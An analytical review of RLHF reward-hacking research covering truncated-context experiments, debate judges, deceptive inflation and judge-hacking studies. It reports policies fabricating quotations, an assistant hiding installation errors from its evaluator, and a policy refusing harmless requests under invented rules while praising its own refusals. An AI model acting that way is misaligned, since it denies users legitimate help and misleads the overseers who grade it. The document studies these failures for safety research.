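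Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention any of this. That is slightly too strong, because a table in the appendix lists the task-specific judge's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the code gives the policy an excerpt, so readers could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand. The paper's first author explained that human judges in the earlier debate study had not had the whole story either. Those judges did have other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Whether a judge without the story is a fair model of a hurried person is a separate question from whether the missing story affected the result.

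### How accurate could the policy have become?

To find out how much the policy could have learned, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each story, both in full and in the shortened form the policy received, along with the question and both options. They asked which option was correct and whether the shortened text was enough to establish this unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full story, it chose the correct option for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions, so its assessments are fairly reliable but not perfect.

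Suppose that the excerpt settles 12% of questions and the policy answers all of these correctly. If it has to guess on the remaining 88%, its expected accuracy is

0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56.

Accuracy is therefore limited to about 56%. This limit isn't strict, because a shortened story may make one option likelier without proving it, and a policy can sometimes eliminate an implausible option without any story. But the policy's actual accuracy was close to this figure, at about 52% before RLHF and about 50% afterwards.

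The low ceiling on correctness weakens one part of the original argument. Wen and colleagues had said that if approval grew disproportionately more than correctness, that would be a sign of misleading behaviour. In the reading task, correctness could rise by only about 4 points, while approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points. Almost any substantial increase in approval would therefore have counted as a sign of misleading behaviour.

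The increase in the false-positive rate is stronger evidence, because the ceiling on the policy's accuracy wouldn't by itself make people accept more of its wrong answers. The evaluators had the full passage, so the policy's arguments worked on people who had more information than the judge it trained against. The human data therefore still support the narrower finding that training against a judge that can't check the passage can produce arguments that mislead people who have three minutes to check it.

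### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then changed the set-up in three ways. They gave the complete story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process 128,000 tokens. They rewrote the prompts so that the policy gave its reasoning before its answer.

The new prompts differed from the old in other ways too. The judge now had to decide whether the chosen answer was correct, and to give a low score to a wrong answer with a faulty argument, a medium score to a right answer with a faulty argument, and a high score to a right answer with a sound argument. Both prompts also described a quotation checker, which compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified. The policy's prompt included a warning that it would lose points for unverified quotations.

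With all these changes, the proxy reward and correctness rose together. The policy's final accuracy was 70–72%, and its answers were split fairly evenly between A and B. This is well above the ceiling of about 56%, so the policy must have used the restored text.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because Chandna and colleagues report a rise from 49% to 72% in one place and from 36% to 70% over 30,000 training episodes in another. Poor reading alone can't easily explain an accuracy of 36%, which is well below chance on a question with two options. Many responses probably contained no answer. The new prompt put the reasoning first, so the policy sometimes reached its length limit before it gave a letter. Chandna and colleagues link a dip in accuracy during the first 75 training steps to such incomplete responses. If these counted as wrong, part of the rise from 36% came from learning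 to finish an answer on time, and the rise of about 23 points from 49% is the better estimate of how much the policy's choices improved.

### Do the cuts explain the original result?

The rerun changed too many things at once to identify a cause, so Chandna and colleagues added an ablation, which restored some of the original conditions to measure their effect. They kept the new model and prompts but, as in the original set-up, withheld the story from the judge and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but correctness did not decline as it had originally.

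| Run | Story text | Model and prompts | Correctness during training | Does true reward fall while proxy reward rises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, repeated | Judge: none; policy: up to 482 tokens | Llama 2, answer before argument | Falls slightly, near 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | Same cuts | Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer | Stays near 50% | No |
| Full rerun | Full story for both | Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer | Rises to 70–72% | No |
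| Not run | Full story for both | Original prompts | Unknown | Unknown |

Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in the original set-up was "entirely due to" the missing text, but their ablation does not support this. They define reward hacking as a rise in proxy reward with a fall in true reward, and by that definition the hacking had already disappeared while the text was still missing. Unless the difference was only noise, something about Llama 2, the old prompts or the training settings must also have contributed.

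They acknowledge that the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the missing text, but argue that the original finding is fragile either way. If the new model made the hacking disappear, the finding may not apply to other models. If the new prompts did, a small increase in realism was enough to remove the hacking. Both points weaken a general claim about RLHF, but neither shows that the missing text caused the original result.

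The conclusion changes under Wen and colleagues' wider definition of hacking, which includes cases where the true reward merely stalls. Chandna and colleagues indicate that the proxy reward rose during training in the runs they plot. If it also rose in the ablation, a policy stuck near 50% would count as hacking under this definition. The ablation and the full rerun share the model and prompts but differ in the text, so in that case restoring the text would have been enough to turn hacking into real improvement.

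In the original study, correctness fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is close to chance, so it could hardly fall further unless the model systematically chose wrong answers. In the ablation, correctness stayed near 50%. Calling the first run hacking and the second not hacking therefore depends on a difference of about two points. The difference of more than 20 points between the ablation and the full rerun is much more convincing evidence about the role of the text.

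### Was it the judge's missing text or the policy's?

Even that larger difference does not show whether the flawed reward model caused the result, because Chandna and colleagues restored the full story to the judge and the policy together. They did not test restoring it to only one of them. If only the policy had received the full story, it could have found the right answer but would have earned little reward for doing so. If only the judge had received it, the judge could have penalised false claims, but the policy would still have had to guess most answers.

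The run with R* as the reward gives a little evidence about the cause. It replaced only the judge, and the policy presumably still received the same short excerpts, but the outcome was milder. This suggests that the text missing from the policy's excerpts does not make wrong answers much more convincing unless the reward also favours convincing arguments.

But R* depended only on the chosen option, so it also removed every incentive to argue well. A reward model with access to the passage would probably reward both a correct choice and a convincing argument. The R* run can't show whether such a reward model would teach a policy to mislead people.

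The quotation checker makes the judge's role in the ablation harder to interpret. If Chandna and colleagues kept the checker when they withheld the story, their judge still had some evidence of whether the policy's quotations were real. Inventing quotations was one of the trained policy's main methods in the original study, so a judge that can recognise invented quotations is considerably harder to fool, even without the story.

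A cleaner experiment would use Llama 3.1 and the same prompts throughout, and give the full story to neither model, the judge alone, the policy alone or both. Each long-context run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs (roughly 580 GPU-hours), which Chandna and colleagues could barely manage on an academic budget. They also had to retune the learning rate, the KL penalty and other settings by hand for the new model. These settings affect how far a policy moves from its starting point, so retuning them may also help explain the different outcomes.

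### Higher accuracy does not rule out misleading answers

Chandna and colleagues measured the proxy reward and correctness but did not ask people to evaluate the answers. They reason that a policy generally has to hack its reward model before it can mislead people, so a run without reward hacking gives little cause for concern. This argument is reasonable if the policy's correctness doesn't improve, but it is less convincing if correctness rises, because a judge can reward accurate choices and persuasive arguments at the same time.

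At the rerun's error rates, the policy gives 51 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and 28 afterwards. If people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, the rates that Wen and colleagues found under the general reward model, they would accept about 24 wrong answers before training and about 20 afterwards. Users would be slightly better off overall, but each remaining error would be much harder to notice, which an experiment that records only accuracy would miss.

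There is no evidence that this happened in the rerun, and the full story and quotation checks may well have made wrong answers easier to reject. Human evaluations of the rerun's answers to questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training would settle the matter. The rerun did not measure persuasiveness, but it shows that RLHF with this type of reward model can improve reading accuracy, which contradicts the impression that it only makes the policy more persuasive.

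The rerun also covers only one of the three original settings. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem as the general one, since it didn't have access to the story even during training. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The direct evidence is therefore about the general reward model, while the headline increase of 24.1 points came from the task-specific one.

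### The programming result

The missing-story objection does not apply to the programming judge, which runs each program on two tests and needs no written context. Chandna and colleagues found a different flaw in the programming experiment, where the code cropped each problem description to 384 tokens. Their summary says this affected about 35% of the descriptions, while their detailed analysis says roughly 30%. The policy's programs were also limited to 384 tokens.

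Both limits could have changed how the policy wrote programs. Penalizing programs that exceed the limit could train the policy to write dense code with fewer helper functions. If part of the problem description is missing, the policy may add complicated branches to cover cases that the missing text might have ruled out. Such programs would be harder for people to check, so some of the decline in readability may come from the length limits instead of the flawed reward.

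Still, about two-thirds of the programming problem descriptions remained complete, while the excerpt was sufficient for only 11–14% of the reading questions. The policy therefore had far more opportunity to improve at programming. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the programming effect, but they didn't rerun the programming experiment with longer limits.

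A more direct explanation for much of the effect is the reward itself, which was given for passing two simple tests. Human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, and a policy that learns to pass one simple test at the expense of full correctness is likely to pass similar ones. Training on all the tests raised correctness and made evaluators' confidence more accurate, which supports this explanation.

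In the programming experiment, a flawed judge probably caused much of the result. Wen and colleagues chose the flaw in advance because it imitated a real human habit. The result is good evidence about what happens when a training judge and the human evaluators share a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about what happens when developers use more thorough tests, and people still disagree about whether to classify the misbehaviour as unintended or induced.

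### The reply on truncation

The original authors reply that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning frameworks such as trlx, the library they used. They accept that frontier companies like OpenAI and Anthropic may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but say that many other companies may still have this problem. They also think it is worth studying how truncation affects a policy's tendency to deceive people.

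Hardware limits could explain why Wen and colleagues used less than Llama 2's full context window. The rerun took eight A100s for three days, which is expensive for a small team, and PPO needs memory for several networks at once. But these limits do not make the task a natural choice. A developer limited to about 500 tokens of text would normally choose passages of that length, and would have little reason to train a policy on questions whose evidence is mostly missing.

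The reply is more persuasive if it concerns accidents. Training software can silently shorten inputs, and a developer may not notice that evidence is missing. On a task without an answer key, the developer would see only a rising proxy reward and increasingly convincing arguments, with no sign that accuracy was stuck near 50%. But counting the policy's answers would show that nearly all were the same letter, and checking a few complete prompts would show where the stories had been cut off.

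## When is it realistic for the judge to see less than the model it grades?

Withholding material from the judge is realistic when the policy has that material but the people the judge stands in for would not. The reading task in Wen and colleagues' study did not meet this condition, because the human evaluators had the whole story and the policy had only the beginning.

In their reply to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defend using a reward model that doesn't see the article. They say that people in a hurry can't check a long article for every answer a model gives, so this setup simulates realistic supervision. They also cite two earlier QuALITY studies whose judges had not read the story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help.

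### How judges without the story did in earlier studies

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a person can get the truth out of experts who know more and may be lying. The experts were people, many from New York University's debate team, who could read all of a science-fiction story of about 6,300 tokens. The judge saw a question, two possible answers and whatever the experts wrote.

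In consultancy, a single expert defends one answer and the judge asks questions. The researchers assigned the answer at random, so the consultant had to defend the wrong one about half the time. In debate, two experts defend opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. In both formats, the experts could include short extracts from the story, which the software highlighted as genuine. These extracts showed judges, on average, only 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies.

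*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts and both people and language models as judges. A program checked whether each quotation exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

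| What the judge had | People judging human experts (Michael and colleagues) | People judging AI experts (Khan and colleagues) | LLMs judging AI experts (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | Not measured | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | About 92.5% (estimate) | About 89% (earlier readers) | 92.5% |

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert, with human judges. The judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

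The accuracies in the table indicate how strongly each judge would reward a policy for being right. Suppose a judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so

a − b = 2 × accuracy − 1.

For the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, this gives a difference of 0.48 between the success rates of honest and dishonest consultants. The dishonest ones deceived the judge 40% of the time, so the honest ones must have succeeded about 88% of the time. A policy that could choose which answer to defend would do much better defending the correct one, even though the judge had never seen the story.

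For the LLM judges of Khan and colleagues, choosing the right answer in consultancy would raise the chance of approval by only 8 percentage points, even with the quotation checker. With an opposing debater, the increase would be 52 points. Chandna and colleagues are therefore right that the earlier judges had important help, but a quotation checker alone might not have been enough help for an automated judge. The LLMs in this comparison date from early 2024 or before, and current ones may make better use of the same evidence.

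The checker did make some difference. When Khan and colleagues removed the experts' quotations, LLM judges became less accurate in both formats, because experts defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did best when they saw quotations and no arguments. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. Wen and colleagues' reward models had neither verified evidence nor an opposing debater to protect them against this.

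Checking quotations also fails to catch genuine passages that an expert has selected to mislead the judge. In 52% of the consultancies that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan and colleagues' study, the figure was 74%. In an example from Wen and colleagues, their policy was asked whether characters called Belphins are robots or aliens. It wrongly chose aliens and supported this with fragments picked from the story. The human evaluator, who had the story, agreed with it.

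Optimising against a judge that hasn't seen the story can make the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues had consultants write several arguments and kept the one that a model without the story found most convincing. As they selected from more arguments, consultants defending wrong answers gained more in persuasiveness than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debate, the same procedure made the judge more accurate. The consultancy result is a warning about RLHF because RLHF also rewards a single model for convincing a judge. But the consultants had to defend the answer they were given, while an RLHF policy can switch to the right answer if that gets more reward.

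The judges in these two studies had no prior opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already held mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Debate again led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who started and ended wrong, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%.

### Missing information, time or skill

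A judge can miss a false claim because it lacks the evidence, has too little time to use it, or can't understand it. Each limit corresponds to a different real situation, and a policy that lacks the facts it needs corresponds to a fourth.

| Who lacks what | Real situation | How to reproduce it in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks information | A user rates an answer based on web pages that only the assistant opened | Withhold the source from the judge, but keep any links, quotations or logs the user would see |
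| The judge lacks time | A rater has a long report and three minutes | Give the judge the source, and train it on hurried ratings or let it check only a few passages |
| The judge lacks skill | A manager approves code they can't follow | Give a weaker judge the same material |
| The policy lacks information | An assistant answers a question about a document it couldn't open | Withhold the source from the policy |

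In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the task-specific reward model learned from the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who lacked information, while the evaluators who measured the outcome lacked time. If a lack of information is meant to simulate a lack of time, it matters how similar their effects are.

Some evidence supports treating an evaluator who has only three minutes with a passage as similar to one who can't see it. A passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, takes about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an evaluator with three minutes could read less than a fifth of it. Before RLHF, the evaluators were right 57–59% of the time, about as often as the people in Khan and colleagues' study who saw only the question and the options (60%). The comparison is loose, because the studies used different people and different selections of questions, and a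 bad argument can make an evaluator do worse than no argument. Still, it suggests that three minutes with the story did not help the evaluators much.

A hurried person can still choose what to check. If an answer depends on one striking quotation, they can search the source for it, which takes seconds if the text is searchable. A judge without the source can't do this, however suspicious the quotation looks.

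Limited time is also a reason to show less to people, but not to reward models. A reward model can process a 5,000-token story in seconds, although this takes more computing power. A developer whose raters are in a hurry can still give the reward model the full source text. The most faithful way to simulate hurried supervision is therefore to collect hurried ratings and train a judge on them with the full source text as input.

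The experts in the earlier QuALITY studies always had the whole story, so those studies are no precedent for withholding it from the policy. Making a policy answer without the relevant passage can show whether training teaches it to bluff, but an experiment on whether training teaches it to hide information has to give it that information first.

### What RLHF rewards when people see only part of what happened

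*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the case in which the policy sees everything and the human evaluator does not. Its main example is software that works in the background, such as an assistant that runs commands and leaves the user a log.

Let G be the true value of everything that happened, and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing only part of it. J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over everything a policy might do. Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it trains the policy to maximise J_obs when the developer wants a high J. The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

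- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with a reference policy, here the policy with the highest true value, J. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It gains approval by making things look better than they are. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference policy's. It gives the evaluator a more accurate impression of its good work, but achieves less true value by doing so. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

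They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, the best-looking one must show at least one of these behaviours. J_obs − J always equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both.

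In one of their examples, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The assistant earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA successfully. If the CUDA installation fails, it loses 5 points, or 5 + r if it hides the error message. The assistant can stop after the drivers, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. An evaluator who sees such a log believes with probability p_H that a failure was hidden.

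The table shows this calculation for r = 5 and a 50% chance of a successful installation. These values are illustrative, but the formulas come from Lang and colleagues.

| What the assistant does | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) if p_H = 0.2 | Apparent value (J_obs) if p_H = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
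| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −6 |

With a trusting evaluator (p_H = 0.2), hiding errors looks best. A successful installation gives the full 11 points. After a hidden failure, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant just stopped, worth 1 point, and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, worth −9. The expected value is −1, and the average of 11 and −1 is 5. RLHF therefore favours hiding errors because of deceptive inflation, although this is truly worth only 1 point.

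A more suspicious evaluator (p_H = 0.7) removes the incentive to hide errors, which exists only if p_H is below 5/(5 + r), or 0.5 here. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on simulated feedback, the behaviour switched where this formula predicted.

Suspicion can also do harm. If the installation has only a 20% chance of success, attempting it is worth −1 on average, so the assistant should stop after the drivers and keep its 1 point. But the suspicious evaluator values the log from stopping there at −6, because it might conceal a failure. RLHF then favours overjustification, in which the assistant makes a visible attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing.

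The theorem describes the policy that RLHF would reach with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so it doesn't show how often real training reaches it. It also assumes that evaluators estimate the value of what they can't see and choose accordingly, apart from some random noise. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic but expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. They also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. It found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had not, but using it requires knowing what evaluators believe about what they can't see.

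The example suggests another problem with reusing ratings from the debate studies. Those raters could see which quotations the program had verified, so they had good reason to trust the verified ones. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn that quotations make an answer more credible. If nobody checks the policy's quotations during training, the reward model resembles the trusting evaluator.

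### How much checking is enough?

A simple calculation shows when a judge without the source can stand in for a hurried person. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an honest argument earns a reward of h. An argument with a fabricated quotation earns f if the judge doesn't check it, and loses c if the judge does. If the judge checks with probability q, fabrication earns (1 − q)f − qc on average. It therefore pays better than honesty when

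q < (f − h)/(f + c).

With h = 0.5, f = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3. A judge with neither the source nor a quotation checker has q = 0, so fabrication earns 0.8 and honesty 0.5. If an answer has five quotations and one is fabricated, a person who has time to look up one at random catches the fabrication with probability 0.2. Fabrication then earns 0.6 on average, which reduces its advantage over honesty from 0.3 to 0.1. If the person looks up two of the five, fabrication earns 0.4 on average, less than honesty.

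Replacing a hurried person with a judge that can't check anything therefore exaggerates the incentive to fabricate if the person rarely checks, and reverses it if they check often enough. Raising the penalty c from 0.2 to 2.2 lowers the threshold to 0.1, so looking up one quotation in five is enough to deter fabrication.

An experimenter who wants to simulate hurried supervision could record what share of quotations evaluators look up and let the training judge check the same share. Varying that share between runs would show how much checking is needed to stop the policy from inventing quotations. In the same runs, the experimenter should also count genuine quotations that the policy takes out of context, because these pass the check and may become more common as fabrication stops earning reward.

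## Does a stronger judge prevent reward hacking?

A judge with the full source text can still make mistakes if it isn't capable enough to use it. In experiments from 2026, stronger judges usually made reward hacking slower or rarer, but they did not reliably prevent it. In one study, a policy trained with a judge that seemed to work very well learned to refuse harmless requests and praise its own refusals.

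### Larger judges delayed reward hacking

The most detailed comparison of judges is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, in which small Qwen3 judges imitate the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran GRPO on three starting policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, using about 117,000 general user requests. At various points in training, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b both scored the policy's answers to 1,000 unseen requests.

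The reward was the judge's expected score on a scale from 0 to 9. If a judge gave a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward was 7.4. Whole-number scores would produce more ties, and GRPO learns nothing from ties.

The simpler judges gave a score without reasoning, and policies learned to hack judges of all four sizes. Most policies eventually earned the maximum reward from the training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, those scores reached a higher peak and began to fall later. Adding a KL penalty didn't help with the 14B judge. The Llama policy hacked it in much the same way at all four penalty weights tested, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

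*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used an answer key and found a similar effect of size. The policies solved grade-school maths problems, and the judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against judges from its own model family, Qwen2.5.

| Judge size | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Steps until the judge was 30% fooled | Policy's accuracy, before and after 150 steps |
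|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 14 | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 17 | 33% → 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% → 33% |

A judge is "30% fooled" when its false-positive rate has risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. The 7B judge took nearly three times as long as the 3B judge to reach that point. Its false-positive rate also levelled off much lower, so in this case the larger judge limited the hacking as well as delaying it.

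But the policy didn't become more accurate under the 7B judge either. It also made no detectable progress when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so it may have been too weak to learn much in 150 steps. A 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, but made no detectable gain under any judge.

Parameter count is an unreliable measure of a judge's strength. Wang also trained the 0.5B policy against judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from other families. The Qwen judge ended up 37% fooled, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and all the models were small.

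There is little evidence so far that reward hacking depends on how far the judge surpasses the policy. In Wang's experiments, a 0.5B policy fooled a 3B judge (six times its size) sooner than a 1.5B policy fooled a 7B judge (about five times its size). Wang tested only 12 pairings, too few to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its lead over the policy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise its reward model more, although they mention internal results that contradict this.

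### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They first distilled the judges from gpt-oss-120b, training them to imitate both its reasoning and its scores. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judges for scores close to those of gpt-oss-120b. This second stage mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

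Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges again came close to the maximum reward, but this time their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Judging by these scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to prevent reward hacking.

The researchers read the answers and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge had learned to refuse requests. It cited a platform policy, invented a rule that banned what the user had asked for, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. When one user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy replied that it wasn't allowed to write essays. gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

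The judge's instructions already warned against answers designed to win a high score. The researchers added rules aimed at this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing requests, behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the 500 harder requests, which include software and maths problems. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on the benchmark, so a result this extreme depends on the starting policy as well as the judge.

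A smaller experiment used 8B judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one. A policy again hacked the non-reasoning judge. Another policy, trained with the reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, partly by adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked down the other answer for missing them.

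No person evaluated the answers systematically, but most users would immediately see that a refusal to write a harmless essay is useless. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can fool several language models without misleading people.

### Accuracy before training did not identify the safer judge

The table compares each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training to what happened during training. Agreement was measured on 738 answers from other models.

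| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result of training, as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
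| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than short reasoning, but worse on average than long reasoning |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet policies hacked it in a way that gpt-oss-120b could detect. The same happened to the 14B judge with rubrics, which had the highest agreement in the table. The agreement test uses ordinary answers, but a policy moves towards unusual ones during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that among judges with similar accuracy before training, the more capable ones performed better during it.

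Reasoning alone didn't prevent hacking either. Without distillation, the 4B reasoning judge's agreement dropped by less than one point, but policies hacked it much as they hacked the non-reasoning judges. The length of the reasoning also mattered, and the short-reasoning judge did poorly. Its reasoning averaged 43 tokens, compared with 200 for the medium version and 982 for the long one, which the main experiments used. It also had less training data (125,000 examples instead of about 165,000), which may explain part of its poor result.

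There are two plausible reasons why distillation made such a difference. It may have made the judges assess answers more carefully, so that simple tricks stopped working. It may also have passed on gpt-oss-120b's mistakes, so that any trick that worked on the training judge also worked on the reference judge. The refusals support the second explanation, because a judge that had only become more careful would not have rewarded them. Both could be true, and the experiment can't separate them because gpt-oss-120b was both the teacher and the reference judge.

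In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that reasoning had the opposite effect in creative writing. They trained a 32B reference judge on Reddit votes for stories and used it to train smaller judges. The judges that reasoned agreed with the reference judge more often than those that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reference judge scored policies higher when they were trained with verdict-only judges.

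In one comparison, researchers trained 4-billion-parameter policies with either a verdict-only judge or a reasoning judge of the same size, then rated the policies with Elo scores, which are based on wins and losses. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961, compared with 803 for the one trained with the reasoning judge. By step 460, the latter had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had received no extra training. In a separate test, partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better policies than the more accurate, fully trained version.

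The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained this way also led to reward hacking in the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues. The reference judges also differed. Raychev and colleagues used one that gave verdicts without reasoning, while Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length. In both studies, the best training judges were those that had learned to judge in the same way as the reference judge. If this pattern is general, a high score from the reference judge partly reflects its similarity to the training judge.

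That interpretation rests on two studies with different tasks and training algorithms. Raychev and colleagues also note that their two types of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, and their follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Weak and strong graders with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the grader marked as met.

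They compared two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other training settings the same. Their reference was a panel of three more recent models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same criteria and never supplied the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their reference judge, so what counts as a strong judge differs between the studies.

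To separate real improvement from exploitation of the grader's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the grader credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. They defined the exploitation rate as

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound.

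| | Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | Science, GPT-4o-mini | Science, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all criteria wrongly credited before training, according to the panel | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality as rated without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7 | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

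With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the two rewards stayed close together. The pattern was the same for larger policies. In the medical experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

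Training with the weak grader still improved the policy. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues give 25%, but their scores imply 19%.) The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in quality when the rubric stays fixed, while the training score keeps increasing.

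### What the exploitation rate can and can't show

The exploitation rate can rise even if the grader makes mistakes no more often. Suppose an answer earns no credit for 100 criteria. If the policy learns to meet ten of them and the grader wrongly credits 10% of the other 90, nine of the 19 new credits are wrong, or 47%. If progress slows and the policy learns to meet only three, the same grader gives about ten wrong credits out of 13, or 76%. These numbers are invented, but they show that part of the rise could come from the policy running out of criteria it can easily meet.

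The growing gap between the training reward and the panel's reward is stronger evidence of hacking, because slower progress would not have widened it if the grader's error rate had stayed constant.

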